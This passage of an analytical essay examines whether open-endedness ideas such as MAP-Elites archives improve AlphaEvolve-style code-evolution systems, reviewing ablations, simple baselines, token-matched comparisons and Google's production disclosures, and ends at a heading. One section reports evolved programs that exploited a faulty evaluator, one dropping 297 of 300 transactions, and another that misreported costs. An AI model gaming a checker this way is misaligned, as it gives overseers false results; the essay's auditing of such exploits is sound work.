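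The best of the 14 AI systems tested got 27.3% of the questions completely right. An answer that names the right parent but the wrong mechanism scores zero. Systems often got individual parts right but gave contradictory answers when they had to combine them. The test dates from July 2026, so newer models may already do better.

People also found the task hard. Even with both papers in front of them, the trained annotators who helped build the benchmark agreed on the type of relation between the two only 84.7% of the time before a third person settled the disputes. Some disagreement about which earlier work AlphaEvolve built on is therefore to be expected.

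Models are much better at the easier task of retrieving the earlier work that inspired a paper. *ResearchBench* (2026) found that language models excel at this in a test covering 12 disciplines. A model could therefore probably list earlier work that AlphaEvolve plausibly drew on, including MAP-Elites, but might be less reliable about what each one contributed.

Zhou and colleagues' categories also help clarify the disagreement about AlphaEvolve. A paper is a hybrid if it takes its driving mechanisms from two or more separate lineages, and a mutation if it modifies one mechanism from a parent. AlphaEvolve is a hybrid if MAP-Elites supplies one of its driving mechanisms, but a mutation of FunSearch if the database is a minor part. To classify it, we need to know how much the database matters to performance, and we can't learn that from citations.

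When AI systems do research, even the people involved can be unsure how an idea spread. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Willison, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI dates its own effort from 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard of the pair's progress and adopted their method, Scientific American reported. But both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed earlier, according to Quanta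 Magazine. The method could therefore have reached OpenAI's model through that earlier work, through rumours, or through Buckmaster and Alpöge's Codex prompts. In a statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI rules out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts over the previous two months. Buckmaster says that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck would not answer whether the model's training had involved user data, according to Scientific American. Bubeck denies trying to strip one of the mathematicians of credit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. A reference list can credit Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa without showing which of these routes the idea took.

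## Whether the ideas improve the systems that use them: evidence from ablations

Citations can't show whether MAP-Elites makes AlphaEvolve any better, but an ablation could.

### What an ablation measures

An ablation measures how much a component adds to a system that already has everything else, compared with whatever replaces it. The rest of the system matters because parts interact, as with the imaginary archive that added 2 points to a weak model and 20 to a strong one. Interaction can also hide a part's value. Suppose a search preserves variety with both MAP-Elites cells and separate islands, and scores 50. It scores 49 without the cells, 49 without the islands and 35 without either. Removing one at a time would suggest that the two together add 2 points, when they add 15. AlphaEvolve's database draws on both methods, so this could easily happen there. Ablations can also exaggerate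 a part's value if the replacement doesn't suit the rest of the system, as with the Model T engine in a modern car.

The choice of replacement matters just as much. A search without an archive still needs some program to work from, and there are several options:

| What the search works from | Builds on earlier results | Can undo a bad change | Keeps different kinds of program |
|---|---|---|---|
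| Always the initial program | No | Yes, by starting again | No |
| Always the newest program | Yes | No | No |
| Always the best program so far | Yes | Yes | No |
| A pool of the highest scorers | Yes | Yes | Only by luck |
| A quality-diversity archive | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An ablation that replaces the archive with the initial program measures the combined benefit of variety and of building on earlier results. To isolate the benefit of variety, the ablation has to replace the archive with the best program so far or the pool of high-scoring programs.

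### AlphaEvolve's own ablations

Novikov and colleagues tested weakened versions of AlphaEvolve on finding faster ways to multiply matrices and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size. They ran each version three times with different random seeds.

| Version | What changed | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | The language model received the same initial program every time | Both |
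| No context | The prompt contained no background on the problem | Both |
| No meta-prompts | The language model could no longer suggest improvements to its own instructions | Matrix multiplication |
| No full-file evolution | The system could change only one function | Matrix multiplication |
| Small model only | One small model replaced the mix of models | Matrix multiplication |

Novikov and colleagues report that every component brought a significant improvement. They present the results as curves, without a table of final scores.

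Only the "no evolution" version tests the database, which it replaces with the initial program. It shows that AlphaEvolve benefits from building on earlier programs. A version that kept only the best program might have recovered all of the loss or none of it. Novikov and colleagues never removed only the part inspired by MAP-Elites, so their ablations don't show whether keeping varied programs helped.

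### Removing only the archive

Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, ran the missing test on an open-source system of similar design. The task was to fit 32 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. They compared three ways of choosing which programs to keep: ordinary MAP-Elites, which uses a regular grid of cells; a variant that builds the cells around a fixed number of centre points; and a pool of high scorers that admitted a new program only if it beat the worst one in the pool.

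The system beat AlphaEvolve's published result of 2.93794 only when it used MAP-Elites, and the variant with centre points did best. This result is the most direct evidence that a quality-diversity algorithm improves a system like AlphaEvolve.

But the best packing by Assumpção and colleagues had a total of 2.93957, only about 0.06% above AlphaEvolve's, and a pass mark between two such close numbers can make a slight difference look decisive. The system also failed to pass the mark when they stopped islands from exchanging programs, and again when they let every island exchange programs with every other. Each of these design choices was "necessary" for the record, so we can't use the record to divide the credit among them.

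The archive also kept a limited kind of variety. Assumpção and colleagues recommend sorting programs by score and evaluation time by default. Such an archive can keep a slow program alongside a fast one, but it doesn't separate programs by the ideas they use.

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, reached the opposite conclusion with a search that keeps only the best program so far, with no archive of others. In each round, a language model writes 64 or 512 edits of that program, and the best edit replaces it if it scores at least as well. On the version with 26 circles, the method reached 2.635983, against AlphaEvolve's 2.635863, which was also slightly above the best published result. The run took under five hours on eight GPUs. The method also narrowly beat AlphaEvolve on an Erdős problem about overlapping functions, but fell 4% short on a problem about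 sums and differences of sets. Beck and colleagues tried adding mechanisms for diversity and for combining solutions, and found all of them unnecessary.

The two results may be compatible, because an archive could reduce the number of attempts needed without raising the final score. Beck and colleagues found their best packing in the fourteenth round, after about 7,200 attempts, and say they weren't trying to minimize that number. Assumpção and colleagues passed AlphaEvolve's score on the same problem after roughly 900 calls to a different model. Without their main additions, their system needed more than twice as many evaluations to match AlphaEvolve. Nobody has compared the two methods with the same model and budget, so this explanation is only a guess.

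Hill Sampling also gets variety from the random choices a language model makes as it writes, which make 512 answers to one prompt differ from each other. Beck and colleagues found this randomness more useful than random changes to the model's weights. Their search creates new variety in every round but discards nearly all of it, whereas an archive keeps some.

AlphaEvolve itself does something similar on many mathematical problems. For these problems, each new program is a search procedure that starts from the best construction the previous best procedure found. The database may keep many kinds of procedure, but they are all used to improve one construction.

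### Replacing the whole pipeline with something simpler

Other researchers have replaced the entire evolutionary procedure. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, spending $20 per method on each problem. Because AlphaEvolve is closed, they used ShinkaEvolve, Sakana AI's open-source system of the same type. Gideoni did some of the work as an intern at Sakana AI, and Risi works there, so the study is unlikely to be biased against ShinkaEvolve.

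They compared it with two baselines:

- *Random sampling* asks a language model for a program from scratch up to 2,000 times and keeps the best answer.
- *Sequential sampling* generates 20 programs, then puts three randomly chosen programs that ran without errors into the prompt for the next 20. It restarts after ten rounds.

Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The table shows five of the nine. Higher is better in every row. AlphaEvolve's scores are for reference, because it probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

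| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

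Both baselines scored higher than ShinkaEvolve in the kissing number row, but that row is a poor test of the methods. None of the three $20 searches came within 150 spheres of the 592-sphere arrangement that mathematicians already knew.

Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, because running all three methods once cost more than $70. A second run could have changed several of these comparisons. On circle packing, they ran ShinkaEvolve three times with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, and it found its best result every time. With a plain prompt, it found that result in only one of three runs. The same hints made both baselines slightly worse. When each method has its own prompt, a comparison can therefore measure the quality of the hints rather than the search.

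Gideoni and colleagues found similar results outside mathematics. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a specialized system, in six of ten machine-learning competitions. They expect the findings to hold at larger budgets, and cite later work in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding mathematical proofs, at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

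These results are stronger evidence against complicated pipelines than against variety. Random sampling produces a fresh program every time, so it can't get stuck on one idea. Sequential sampling ignores scores when it chooses which programs to reuse, so it gives up selection for quality. It resembles picking parents at random, which did slightly better than selecting for closeness to the exit in Lehman and Stanley's deceptive maze.

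### When a better question matters more than a better search

The largest improvement in the study came from changing one of the problems. The uncertainty inequality problem is to find how tightly a certain kind of function and its frequency spectrum can both be confined, and lower scores are better. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 by searching over combinations of a few standard polynomials. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all improved this to 0.3521.

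Gideoni and colleagues then let the search use more polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines now reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The reformulation improved the result by about 0.0039, roughly twenty times the 0.0002 gained by searching under the old formulation. Conversely, limiting the circles in the packing problem to a radius of 0.1 made all three methods stop at the same lower total of 2.514.

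People had chosen the formulation in each case. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that current systems have only a "confined form of open-endedness", because they search freely within a problem but don't change the parts of the set-up that matter most. This criticism partly supports open-endedness researchers, who have long wanted algorithms that invent their own problems. POET did this with obstacle courses, but AlphaEvolve relies on its users to supply the problems.

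### How many runs a fair comparison needs

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a comparison can depend on the number of runs. It tested three evolutionary strategies (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 iterations for each combination. OpenEvolve combines islands with an archive, which *LEVI* (2026) describes as a simple form of MAP-Elites. EvoX changes its rule for selecting programs as it runs, and AdaEvolve adjusts how widely it explores.

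The table gives the expected best score (higher is better) from one run and from forty runs on two of the tasks. The Cloudcast task is to find a cheap way to send data to many places, and the scheduling task is to find an order in which transactions can be processed quickly.

| Strategy | Cloudcast, 1 run | Cloudcast, 40 runs | Scheduling, 1 run | Scheduling, 40 runs | Transactions its best program scheduled |
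|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 | 4,229 | 4,973 | About 255 of 300 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 | 4,255 | 4,386 | 300 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 | 4,766 | 21,277 | 3 of 300 |

On Cloudcast, EvoX ranks last after one run but first after forty. On the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle, AdaEvolve leads after one run and EvoX after forty. A researcher who ran each strategy once would probably have recommended the wrong one for use with many runs. The single ShinkaEvolve runs by Gideoni and colleagues could mislead in the same way, and AlphaEvolve's three runs per version are only a little better.

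More iterations didn't always help either. AdaEvolve reached its best scheduling score after 40 iterations, and the other 160 didn't improve it. On a server-management task with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with 4 long runs and OpenEvolve with 36 short ones. Any fixed number of runs and iterations will therefore favour some strategies over others.

The 21,277 in the table comes from a faulty evaluator. It checked that a schedule contained no duplicates, but not that it included every transaction. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each of three workloads and dropped the other 297. Two of AdaEvolve's forty runs exploited this flaw, so a study with one or two runs would probably have missed it. EvoX ranks last on this task with forty runs, although it is the only strategy whose best program scheduled every transaction.

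Even a valid record can mislead if the search contributed little to it. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, Sander (2026) broke ten circle-packing records for $27.72 with a system that keeps only the single best program. But the simple starting program had already beaten all ten records before the language model changed anything, and the next fourteen iterations raised the total over twelve targets by only about 1%. The records therefore add little to the evidence that archives are unnecessary.

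### Comparing searches by tokens

In October 2026, Oved, Pony and colleagues argued in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that most comparisons also use the wrong budget. Researchers usually let each method propose the same number of candidate programs. But evolutionary prompts use more tokens than requests for a fresh program, which need only a description of the task. An evolutionary prompt includes the current program and part of the archive, and both grow during a run.

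Oved and colleagues counted the tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, in the logs of 600 runs. A proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the strategy and task, while a fresh sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. With 24 million tokens, a researcher could generate 1,000 proposals at 24,000 tokens each or 4,800 fresh samples at 5,000 each. A comparison that allows 1,000 of each therefore gives random sampling about a fifth of the compute.

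They repeated the comparison with equal numbers of tokens and with checks for programs that exploited the evaluator. Evolution beat random sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of strategy and task, and sampling was very slightly ahead in one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution won by 23–28%. AdaEvolve's apparent fivefold advantage on scheduling shrank to 2%. One of EvoX's best Cloudcast programs had misreported its costs, so part of the change in ranking on that task may also be an artefact.

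Two things limit how far this result counts against evolution in general. First, Oved and colleagues had too few random samples to use more than about a fifth of the evolutionary logs. At that point, sampling had nearly stopped improving while evolution was still rising, so the margins are lower bounds. Second, evolution's advantage depended on the model. It averaged 7% with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which was used in the main comparison. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 30% on the three tasks outside mathematics and 53–59% on Cloudcast alone.

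Evolution may help on the Heilbronn problem because, as Oved and colleagues suggest, editing a good arrangement keeps leading to better ones. On the other tasks, a fresh attempt was almost as good. If this explanation is right, the value of an archive depends on whether a problem has stepping stones, as open-endedness researchers would predict. But these comparisons replace the whole evolutionary loop, so they don't show whether the stepping stones have to be varied.

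The audit also suggests that an archive of different programs may not contain different ideas. In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit.

### The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine

Some of the evidence favouring archives comes from inside the field. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-rewriting coding agent inspired partly by open-endedness research. The system starts with one simple agent and archives every later version that still works and can still edit code. Any archived version can be selected as a parent, but those with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be chosen. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of itself.

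After 80 iterations, the system raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, from 20.0% to 50.0%. Its score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language models did not change, so the gains came from better tools and procedures around them.

In an ablation, Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the newest agent. This version did worse on both benchmarks, and they conclude that open-ended exploration is essential for sustained gains.

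That conclusion is too strong for this comparison. Suppose the first agent scores 20%, its child 26% and its grandchild 22%. A search without an archive has to continue from the 22% agent, while one that kept only the best agent would go back to the 26% one. The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine allows this kind of recovery and also preserves variety, and the experiment doesn't separate the two benefits. Zhang and colleagues point out that old agents sometimes led to improvements long after their discovery, which suggests that variety helped too. To measure how much, they would have needed a version that always built on the best agent. The comparison in *Hyperagents* (2026), a follow-up, also replaces each agent with the next.

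### Asking agents for similar ideas

Another experiment had no archive to remove and instead varied the ideas directly. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) used MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past machine-learning competitions, where agents can earn medals by the same standards as human entrants. The agents began each task with up to five draft solutions and then improved them.

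In a first analysis of 11,000 existing attempts, agents that planned a wider range of model types tended to win more medals. But the agents with the most variety also ran on the strongest language models, so the strength of those models could explain the pattern.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with one language model, DeepSeek R1, two kinds of agent and 22 tasks, with ten runs for each. They told the ordinary agents to try different approaches and to make their drafts progressively more complex, and showed them descriptions of their earlier drafts. For the low-diversity agents, they removed both instructions and asked for ideas similar to the earlier drafts.

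The change reduced the diversity of ideas, as intended. The ordinary agents used at most two model types in their first five drafts on 40% of tasks, and the low-diversity agents did so on 70%. The change also lowered the share of attempts that won a medal, by 6.9 percentage points for one kind of agent and 8.4 for the other.

This is good evidence that a narrow set of starting ideas can hurt a research agent. It is weaker evidence that encouraging variety helps, because the low-diversity agents were told to repeat themselves rather than simply not encouraged to vary their ideas. A third group with neutral instructions would have helped separate these effects. Removing the instruction about complexity may also have caused some of the harm, since starting with a simple solution is often good practice whether or not it increases variety.

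One of the two kinds of agent used a greedy search, which concentrates on improving its best solutions, and it still benefited from more varied drafts. This fits Hill Sampling, which generates many different edits and keeps only the best. In both cases the language model supplies the variety, and neither system needs MAP-Elites to preserve it. The experiments therefore support the field's general claim that variety helps a search, but they give much less support for crediting the field's particular algorithms. The strongest evidence for those algorithms is the one circle-packing comparison by Assumpção and colleagues, and the results of Beck and colleagues count against it.

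### Why small public tests may not carry over to production

Google uses AlphaEvolve on engineering problems that differ from these tests in several ways. The most important may be the cost of running a candidate program. Comparing searches by tokens makes sense when evaluation is nearly free, as it is for a packing of 26 circles. Let the tokens for a fresh sample cost 1 unit, those for an evolutionary proposal cost 6, and the evaluation of either program cost e. A proposal then costs (6 + e)/(1 + e) times as much as a fresh sample:

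| Cost of one evaluation (e) | Cost of a proposal relative to a fresh sample |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 times |
| 1 | 3.5 times |
| 10 | 1.5 times |
| 100 | 1.05 times |

If evaluating a program takes many hours of computing, a team can't run thousands of attempts. Hill Sampling's 7,200 attempts would be infeasible if each one needed 100 hours. The larger prompt also hardly matters in such cases, so an archive that halved the number of attempts would be very valuable, even if a simpler method eventually reached the same score.

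Many of the public problems also leave little room for improvement. AlphaEvolve matched but did not beat the best known construction on about 75% of its more than 50 mathematical problems, and Novikov and colleagues think many of those constructions are already optimal. When every method reaches the same best result, a test can't show which search is better. Large production software may have much more room for improvement, making it more like the Heilbronn problem than circle packing.

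An archive could be less useful in production. Engineers often start from a good program and know which part of it is slow, so they may need less exploration. Stronger language models might also suggest more varied ideas on their own. *LEVI*, whose archive descends directly from quality-diversity work, argues that a stronger search architecture can substitute for a larger model. If so, a developer that already has the largest models would gain less from the archive than a small laboratory would. The opposite is also possible, as in the imaginary example where the archive helped a strong model more, and Oved and colleagues have too few results with different models to show which is more common.

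A direct test would run AlphaEvolve on a production task with the same models, prompts and evaluators, and change only the database. One version would keep only the best program, another would keep a pool of high scorers, and a third would use the current mixture of MAP-Elites and islands. Each version would need enough runs to rule out luck. Google DeepMind is in the best position to do this, but the white paper contains no such comparison.

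## What developers disclose about use in production

Google hasn't published that test, but it has published figures for what AlphaEvolve's programs achieved in production. Among systems that draw on open-endedness research, AlphaEvolve has the most detailed public record of use by a frontier developer.

### How Google measured the 2025 results

The first result concerns Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine with free processors but no free memory can't accept another job, so its processors are stranded. AlphaEvolve started from the rule Borg was already using to rank suitable machines for each job, and evolved a replacement. If a job would take a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the new rule gives the machine this score:

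score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms favour machines whose free resources are in the same proportion as the job's needs. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 free processors and 16 gigabytes of free memory scores −3. If it had 64 gigabytes free instead, it would score about −4.9, because the job would leave it with plenty of memory but few processors to use it.

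Novikov and colleagues scored candidate rules in a simulator, using past records of workloads and capacity. They tested the best one on recent data that the search had not seen, then deployed it across the whole fleet. Measurements after deployment matched the simulator's results and showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's fleet-wide computing resources. This is good evidence because it comes from real operation, but the white paper gives no margin of error and doesn't explain how the team estimated what the old rule would have achieved after every machine had switched.

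The 0.7% is also hard to connect to open-endedness. According to the announcement by Novikov and colleagues, an early version of AlphaEvolve found the rule, which Google had been using for over a year by May 2025. It is unclear whether that version already had a database inspired by MAP-Elites.

The second result is a faster kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. Training Gemini involves multiplying very large matrices, and the kernel splits each multiplication into tiles that the chip can handle efficiently. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the hardware. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the size. The team collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, then used half the shapes in the search and kept the other half for testing. They timed candidate rules on real TPUs, Google's AI chips. The kernel ran 23% faster on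 average with the new rule than with the one experts had designed.

Google says this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It doesn't say in the white paper whether the team compared two training runs or calculated the saving from the kernel's share of the work. The 1% saving is compatible with the kernel's speedup. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 18.7% less time, so total training time would fall by 1% if the kernel had taken up about 5.3% of it.

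The third result, reported without a percentage, is that AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU. The chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. According to the white paper, other design tools independently found the same improvement later in the process. AlphaEvolve found it earlier, but the chip would probably have had it anyway. Google's public announcement describes the circuit but doesn't mention that other tools found the improvement too.

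AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a kernel for the Transformer's central operation, by 32% in a model that runs on GPUs, and sped up the surrounding code by 15%. The white paper presents this as a demonstration and doesn't say that Google deployed the faster code.

### What Google has added since

The later disclosures cover more applications in less detail. Google Cloud repeated the 0.7%, 23% and 1% figures in December 2025. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve in designing its next TPUs. The system had also found better cache replacement policies (the rules for deciding which data to drop from fast memory) in two days instead of months. In Spanner, Google's database, it had cut write amplification (the ratio of the data actually written to the data a user asked to write) by 20%. It had also suggested compiler strategies that reduced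 the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%.

None of these figures comes with a description of the test that produced it. A 20% reduction in write amplification could save Google a great deal or very little, depending on how much of Spanner's running cost comes from writing data. The cache figure measures the time saved in finding the policies, not any speedup from using them. The post also quotes Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, on a TPU circuit that was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon. It is unclear from the post whether this is the circuit for which the other tools had found the same improvement.

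Google began selling AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. The launch post, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), repeated the May results for Google's own infrastructure and added statements from customers. The payments company Klarna said that AlphaEvolve had tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks and doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines. That would be a far larger gain than the 1% saving on Gemini, but Klarna didn't say what its engineers, or a simpler search, could have achieved in the same time. Its pipeline may also have had much more room for improvement than Gemini's.

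The accuracy gains reported for AlphaEvolve at the advertising company WPP changed between posts. Google reported gains of 10% in May, but in July WPP's own data scientist gave a range of 5–10%, depending on the use.

### What a 1% saving is worth in days

Of all these figures, the 1% cut in training time is the easiest to convert into a delay. If the same training takes 0.99 times as long, each hour on the chips is worth 1/0.99, or 1.0101, times as much. Suppose that better methods make training three times as efficient every year. The saving is then equivalent to:

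365 × ln(1.0101) / ln(3) ≈ 3.3 days of progress

The answer depends on the assumed rate, for which estimates differ widely.

| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | Value of a 1% cut in training time |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5.3 days |
| 3-fold | 3.3 days |
| 10-fold | 1.6 days |
| 50-fold | 0.9 days |

Anson Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year, which makes 1.6 days the better central estimate. A developer can also make up for a missing improvement by buying more chips. If compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year on top of a threefold gain from software, the estimate falls from 3.3 days to about 1.5.

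The calculation assumes that Google uses the saved time for more training, that extra compute helps as much as better software does, and that progress is smooth. It also treats training time as a measure of compute used, which is reasonable if the number of chips stays the same. Over a three-month training run, a 1% saving is about 22 hours, so the "days of progress" are not calendar days saved in any one run.

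If Google keeps using the faster kernel, every later model might arrive a few days earlier than it otherwise would have, but the tenth model would be no further ahead than the first. The benefit ends when Google changes the hardware or replaces the kernel.

These few days are the value of one rule for one kernel. They leave out the scheduling rule, the later work on TPUs and anything Google has not disclosed, so they can't be used to estimate the value of AlphaEvolve as a whole. They can't be credited to open-endedness research either, because the rule also depended on Gemini's ability to write code, the engineers who set up the tests and the rest of the search.

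The saving in engineering time might be worth more than the 1%. The white paper says that work that had taken several months now took days, while the announcement says it had taken weeks. Neither gives the number of engineers, so the saving can't be converted into a delay.

### Muon, a method with a better public record

Developers have disclosed much more about Muon, an *optimizer*, which is the rule for changing a network's weights after each batch of training data. They have published tests of this single method, and outsiders can learn a lot from them.

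AdamW, the usual choice for language models, adjusts the step for each weight separately. Muon treats each matrix of weights as a unit. It works roughly as follows:

1. Keep a running total of recent suggested changes to the matrix, with older ones fading away. This total, M, is the momentum.
2. Write M as UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe a set of independent directions and Σ says how strongly M pushes in each one.
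3. Replace M with UVᵀ, which pushes equally in every direction, and change the weights accordingly.

If M has strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 in three directions, an ordinary step mostly follows the first. Muon gives all three about the same strength, so the network also learns from the weaker ones. Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result by repeating a short series of matrix multiplications, usually five times.

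Keller Jordan and six colleagues published Muon in 2024 with open code. PyPI's *Muon optimizer*, the download page for that code, lists Muon's early results, including a 1.35-fold improvement in the record for training a small model to the level of GPT-2. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) show in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that an older optimizer called Shampoo produces the same update as Muon if it uses only the current batch and keeps no running averages. They also trace Muon's way of choosing a step to earlier work on spectral descent.

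Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, then tested whether the gain survived at a larger scale. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that Muon's advantage at first shrank as the team trained larger models on more text, partly because some weights kept growing. The team fixed this by adding weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, and by adjusting the size of the steps to the shape of each matrix. With these changes, Muon matched AdamW with about 52% of the training compute.

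Muon's compute-equivalent gain is 1/0.52, or about 1.9. The conversion used for AlphaEvolve's kernel equates this to about seven months of progress at a threefold yearly rate, or three and a half months at a tenfold rate. Muon's gain would therefore represent about 65 times as much progress as the kernel's, whatever the rate. These estimates of delay are again upper limits.

Other groups have repeated the comparison under different conditions, which shows where the claim holds. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) trained two language models and two image models with each optimizer, using the same initial weights for both runs of each model.

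| Source | Models | Basis of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Language models of several sizes | Training compute | Muon matches AdamW with 52% as much |
| *When Does Muon Actually Win?* | Two language and two image models | Amount of data | Muon wins all 20 paired tests |
| *When Does Muon Actually Win?* | The same four models | Training time | Muon leads on images, AdamW on language |
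| Khona and colleagues | Language models with up to 72 billion parameters | Amount of data, with very large batches | Muon stays effective where AdamW gets worse |

AdamW leads on language when optimizers are compared by training time, because Muon's extra calculations took up more than half of the total in that experiment. Developers can reduce this time by spreading the calculations over many chips, as Moonshot and NVIDIA have both done. Muon was also more sensitive to its settings. With one setting chosen at random, it would be expected to fall 13.7% short of the best result, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. So even for Muon, "twice as efficient" is true only for a particular measure and amount of tuning.

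Several developers have said that they use Muon. According to PyTorch, the project behind a widely used machine-learning library, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a variant called MuonClip, and Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5 and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V4. The PyTorch library now includes Muon, and its documentation credits the "original" adjustment to Jordan and the "match_rms_adamw" adjustment to Moonshot. A researcher studying influence can therefore trace the idea from its inventors, through a published fix, to named frontier models.

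Nobody has published a version of Kimi K2 trained with AdamW, so the gain from Muon in that model is an extrapolation from smaller experiments. The developers named here all release their models' weights, and a more secretive company could use Muon without telling anyone. Muon's effect is easier to isolate than that of AlphaEvolve's program database, because a researcher can change the optimizer and leave everything else alone.

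### What developers leave out

Developers rarely publish their failures. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, Alexander Novikov says the team looks for critical pieces of software where a speedup would have the most impact. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the published results unrepresentative. Suppose a team tries 40 components, saves 1% with each of four and gets nothing from the other 36. Someone who hears only about the four successes would expect the next attempt to save 1%, when the average is 0.1%. Google hasn't said how many production problems AlphaEvolve has failed on, although it did publish AlphaEvolve's success rate on mathematical problems.

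Google has been more open about a different system. In *MaxKernel*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that writes TPU kernels by planning, testing and revising the code. They released the agent and tested four ways of running it on the same 50 public tasks, all with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Method | Correct kernels | Faster than the standard compiler | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
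| 100 separate attempts without feedback | 10 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 1.08× |
| One series of revisions (median of five runs) | 48 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 1.39× |
| Best of five separate series | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 1.62× |
| Search that keeps extending the three fastest kernels | 50 of 50 | 31 of 50 | 1.48× |

The table includes the failures, and even the best method produced no speedup on 16 of the 50 tasks. It also compares different kinds of search, which AlphaEvolve's production figures don't. None of the four methods uses a quality-diversity archive. On eight production kernels that people had already optimized, MaxKernel's versions ran 2.32 times as fast as the reference code, and the human-written versions ran 2.02 times as fast. Google therefore has a way to write fast kernels without the field's best-known algorithm, though nobody has published a direct comparison with AlphaEvolve.

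Developers also tend to report how much faster an operation became without reporting its share of total running time. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speedups of 1.25 to 17 times on production workloads. A 17-fold speedup saves less than 0.1% of the total time if the operation took up 0.1% of it, while a 1.25-fold speedup saves 4% if the operation took up 20%. Google's 1% figure is therefore more useful than its 23% figure, but few other disclosures include anything like the 1% figure.

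Developers usually don't disclose the cost of finding an improvement either. Google hasn't said how much computing AlphaEvolve used to find the tiling rule, or how many experiments failed. The search probably cost little compared with 1% of Gemini's training, but a small customer could spend more on a search than the resulting improvement saves.

The hardest missing detail to establish is where an idea came from. A language model that proposes a tiling rule may have derived it from the test results, reproduced it from a paper in its training data or taken it from a hint in the engineer's prompt. The first would support crediting the search, and the second would mean that whoever wrote the paper deserves part of the credit. Developers could publish the prompts and the sequence of programs that led to a result, as the AlphaEvolve team did in part for matrix multiplication, but they seldom do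 this for production code.

A company can disclose little without acting in bad faith, because it has good commercial reasons to keep its methods secret and its engineers have little reason to test why a deployed improvement works. But a company that sells the system also gains from publishing its successes, and all of Google's production figures since December 2025 have appeared in posts that promote AlphaEvolve.

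### What transparency rules ask for

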